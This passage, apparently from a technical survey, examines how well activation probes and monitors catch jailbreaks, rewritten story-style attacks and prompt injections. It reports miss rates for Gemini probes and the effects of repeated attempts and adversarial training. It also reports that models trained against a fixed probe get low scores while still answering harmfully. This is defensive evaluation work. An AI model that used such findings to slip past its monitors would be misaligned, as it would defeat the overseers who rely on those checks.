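failures in a row. For 300 attempts and a 5% chance of success, that is about 17,500, or 58 times the attacker's budget. Even this assumes that the attacker's attempts resemble the testers' and that each attempt is independent of the others.

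Attempts at the same request often aren't independent, because some requests are easier to disguise than others. If 20% of attempts succeed and every request is equally hard, at least one of ten attempts will succeed for 89% of requests. If attempts always succeed for a fifth of requests and never for the rest, ten attempts per request will still succeed for only 20%.

Kramár and colleagues tested their cybersecurity monitors against repeated attempts by running the rewriting attack from 20 independent starts for each of 100 harmful requests. They used the share of first attempts that succeeded to estimate the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts.

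A request that succeeded once in 20 attempts would thus succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. They compared these estimates with an attacker that got up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had passed the monitor and obtained harmful help. Across the 100 requests, this attacker did worse than simple repetition. Feedback helped GPT-5 greatly in Blandfort and Graham's experiment, so the result may reflect this particular attacker more than the value of feedback in general. It does show that a single-attempt success rate can badly understate how often an attacker succeeds by repeating a request, even without learning from earlier attempts.

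### Three kinds of attack on the Gemini probes

The same team tested each monitor on several sets of attacks. The plain attacks are short harmful requests that cybersecurity experts selected and labelled. To make the known jailbreaks, the team applied publicly available methods, such as adding a suffix, to those requests. To make the rewritten attacks, the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each request into a story. The probes' training data included neither known jailbreaks nor rewritten attacks.

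The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks each monitor missed, and the last two give the share of harmless cases it flagged.

| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms, long coding prompts | False alarms, security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 1.72% | 6.56% |
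| MultiMax variant | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

The selected probe is the one the team chose for its further experiments, and the AlphaEvolve probe came from an automated search through about 2,500 designs. The two perform similarly on plain attacks. The selected probe misses about a fifth as many known jailbreaks as the AlphaEvolve probe, but about 50% more rewritten attacks. If a company tested only one of these two kinds of disguised attack, its choice of probe would depend on which kind it tested.

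Of the 431 prompts in the rewritten set, the selected probe missed 183 and the AlphaEvolve probe missed 119. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The choice of training run could partly explain it, since the team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. The difference between the two designs in overall weighted error wasn't statistically significant.

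The selected probe missed known jailbreaks less often than plain requests, even though the jailbreaks contain those same requests. Perhaps it reacts to the text jailbreaks add around a request. A test made up only of known jailbreaks would therefore have given this probe a lower miss rate than a test of plain requests.

The team trained the MultiMax variant with weighted averages over tokens, then scored messages by their highest-scoring tokens instead. It missed under 4% of the rewritten attacks, but raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless coding prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security. Its false positive rate on short ordinary traffic was only 1.88%, so a test limited to short messages would have missed most of this problem.

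Changing how the threshold is chosen can have a similar effect in the other direction. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5, a probe of the selected design missed 69.61% of the rewritten attacks. Its false positive rate on short ordinary traffic was 0.21%, compared with 0.7% under the later weight. The team changed the weight once, because the miss rates were so high, and published both sets of results. The change may also have made a different training run rank best, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

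Kramár and colleagues caution that their techniques do little against adaptive attacks, and they describe the field as a long way from adversarial robustness in this domain. They suspect that labelling mistakes account for some of the errors. They also write that every method missed at least 1% of the known jailbreaks, but in their own results the MultiMax variant missed only 0.8%.

Even the rewritten attacks are a fairly mild test, because they are a fixed set of stories that nobody tailored to individual monitors. The AlphaEvolve probe missed 27.61% of those stories, and an attacker who targeted that probe could well get more past it.

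### Training on attacks

A defender who has found attacks can train on them. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used for images, solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\right]$$

$\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts, $f_\theta(x')$ is the classifier's output, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. Training alternates between searching $S(x)$ for the input with the highest loss and adjusting the weights to reduce that loss.

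If an attacker can move the activation only a limited distance, the worst-case attack on a linear probe can be computed exactly, because the worst move is directly opposite the probe's weight vector $w$. Training can then use the logit after that move in place of the ordinary one. Text attacks have no such exact solution, so a gradient-guided suffix search would have to produce a new attack for each example at each training step.

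*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search for adversarial text with a search over continuous embeddings. At each training step, the method used ten gradient steps to shift the embeddings of a harmful request so that a harmful answer became more likely, then trained the model to refuse anyway. The shift was limited to 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length. One update of a 7-billion-parameter model took 3.2 seconds for 64 examples, while an earlier method that trained on text suffixes took 26 minutes for 256.

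Models trained only on shifted embeddings often resisted text attacks too. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of the suffix search fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, and that of AutoDAN, which writes text in front of the request, fell from 65% to zero. The success rate of PAIR, which has a language model reword the request, fell only from 90% to 77.5%. On the small model Phi-3-Mini, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time both before and after training.

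A second version of the training, with a different loss, did much better against PAIR. It cut PAIR's success rate to 7.5% on Mistral-7B, and on Phi-3-Mini none of the three attacks succeeded. The paper calls this 100% robustness, but the test used only 40 requests. Zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.2% for each attack, at 95% confidence, and other attacks could succeed more often.

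The paper also found a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resisted continuous attacks and how well they resisted text suffixes. This is encouraging but limited evidence that soft prompts can stand in for suffixes. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four models, and all of them were versions of one 2-billion-weight model trained on continuous attacks. PAIR's results show that the finding doesn't extend to every kind of text.

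Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed a simpler gap. Their training requests were mostly commands, such as "Tell me...". The trained models tended to refuse requests in that style, even harmless ones, but answer the same requests when phrased politely.

Later work has confirmed part of the original finding and limited the rest. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) still credits continuous training with a considerable gain against text attacks, but *MixAT* (2025) found that models trained this way remain vulnerable to stronger ones. MixAT therefore shifts the embeddings of real adversarial text, so that training covers both kinds of input. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which studies models that, like probes, output a score, observes that researchers rarely test whether such methods transfer to other attacks.

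Even after adversarial training, a low attack success rate means little unless the attacker's computation is also reported. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models of many sizes as classifiers, for tasks such as spam detection, and attacked them with short suffixes. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, including against adversarially trained classifiers. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so very large models might eventually favour the defender, but this is an extrapolation.

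These studies trained whole models, and that training can change how a model represents a request. Training a probe on a fixed model can only change how the probe scores the model's activations. If an attack removes the relevant information from those activations, adversarial training of the probe can't restore it.

### Training the activations

Two methods from 2026 do change the activations. One, from *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026), uses pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain prompt and the same prompt with adversarial text around or inside it. It trains the model so that its activations on the adversarial prompt match those on the plain one. The training matches activations at every layer, but only on the last few tokens before the answer, usually about six, which are the same in both prompts.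 The paper compares this with a method that trains the model to give the same output for both prompts.

On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, which defence worked better depended on the attack. Attacks from a fixed benchmark of prompt injections succeeded 4.4% of the time with output training and 29.6% with activation training. When Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time with output training and 37.0% with activation training.

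The problem is clearer on Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, where both methods brought the success of fixed injections close to zero but neither held up against the trained attacker. Shah and colleagues think better settings might have helped. Against jailbreaks, activation training brought the trained attacker's success close to zero on three of the five models.

None of this tested a probe, and the training could make a probe's task easier or harder. For a jailbreak, the plain prompt is the bare harmful request, so the training should make a disguised request look more like an obvious one at those last tokens. For a prompt injection, the plain prompt is the user's innocent task, so a probe for injections at the same tokens would presumably have less to detect.

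*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the probe's score to train the model. The model soon got low scores from a fixed probe while still giving harmful answers, but harmful answers declined when the researchers kept updating the probe during training. A low score from a probe used in training is therefore poor evidence about the model's behaviour, and developers need a separate check.

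The trained models almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish. Many other answers were garbled. In the honesty tests, which used a reasoning model, the answers stayed coherent, and the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to as much as 75%.

The models also resisted a suffix search and an attack that writes the opening of the answer. The paper states that these attacks "cannot establish model security", because nobody had adapted them to this form of training. It presents the results as a proof of concept, which is about the most that non-adaptive attacks can support.

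They also trained new probes on the finished models. These detected harmfulness with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, close to those on the original models, and dishonesty with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. New probes could still use the information in the models, but the test cases came from the same source as the probes' training data and included no attacks on the probes.

### Attack types left out of training

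Testers can imitate a new attack by leaving an entire type of attack out of the probe's training data and then testing the probe on it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) did this with 13 collections of prompts and three open models, testing on each collection with a probe trained on the others. The paper cites earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts scored 8 to 16 AUROC points lower (where 100 is perfect) in this kind of test than in an ordinary one.

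They recovered some of the loss by following the user's message with an instruction to classify it, and reading the activations at the end of that instruction. This gained up to about 4 points on average. Asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

Averages hid some large effects. A neutral instruction to read the message carefully changed one model's average by less than half a point, but only because gains on two collections offset a fall from 83 to 63 on another. If an attacker can choose the type of attack, the worst collection matters more than the average.

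The choice of harmless examples also affects how well a probe performs. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared conversations that contained an injection with the same conversations without it. Standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the usual test but only 0.87 against these clean versions. Training with matched harmless examples raised the latter to 0.98, at least for applications in the probe's training data.

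*BASIS* (2026) found that a probe trained on any one of six types of prompt injection ranked the other five perfectly. But the six types, which include telling the model to ignore its instructions and faking the end of a task, are similar, and none adapts to the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that a probe blocked most plain harmful prompts but none of the adaptively attacked ones.

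Counting prompts can exaggerate how much such tests cover. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors on twelve families of jailbreak, and found that one family's published examples all made the same request with different suffixes. The researchers therefore built 850 examples, each with a different request, reusing the published suffixes without searching for new ones. They also ran the requests without suffixes. Good results on this set show that a probe can handle borrowed suffixes on many subjects, but not that it can withstand an attacker who searches for a suffix against it.

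The number of families also limits the claim. If a probe passes on all twelve families when each is new to it, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on at most 22% of the families attackers might invent. Even that bound assumes the twelve are a random sample of those families, which they aren't, because they include only published methods.

### When the model changes

A test result applies to the version of the model that produced the activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models, and tested the unchanged probes again. The 2,520 combinations covered four kinds of probe, six layers and twelve kinds of update.

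Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43 to 54% of cases, and in about 14% the AUROC ended below 0.70. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes for whether the model would refuse degraded least. Many of the 2,520 combinations are near-duplicates, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would, but the difference between the two kinds of update is very large.

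The information was usually still present but had moved. Duan could realign the new activations with the old ones without labelled examples, and in a separate test this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The repair restores accuracy on ordinary data, but Duan's experiments involved no attackers. A defender who realigns a probe after fine-tuning therefore still has to repeat the attacks before claiming that the new version is as robust as the old one.

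### A model claim

A claim that others can check names the probe, the model version, the threshold, the attack space, the attacker's access and budget, and the result. For the selected Gemini probe and the rewritten attacks, it could look like this:

| Part of the claim | Selected Gemini probe |
|---|---|
| Probe | Attention probe that takes the highest weighted average over ten-token windows, halfway up the model |
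| Model version | Gemini 2.5 Flash, as tested for the January 2026 paper |
| Threshold | Set on separate validation data; false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.71% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks |
| Attack space | Text only: stories that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes around short requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Access | No weights or gradients; an automated search had already improved the instructions for writing the stories |
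| Budget | One story per request |
| Result | The probe missed 183 of 431 attacks, or 42.46% (95% interval about 38 to 47%) |

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests the test included. With three independently written stories per request, an attacker would get at least one past the probe on 42% to 81% of requests, depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty.
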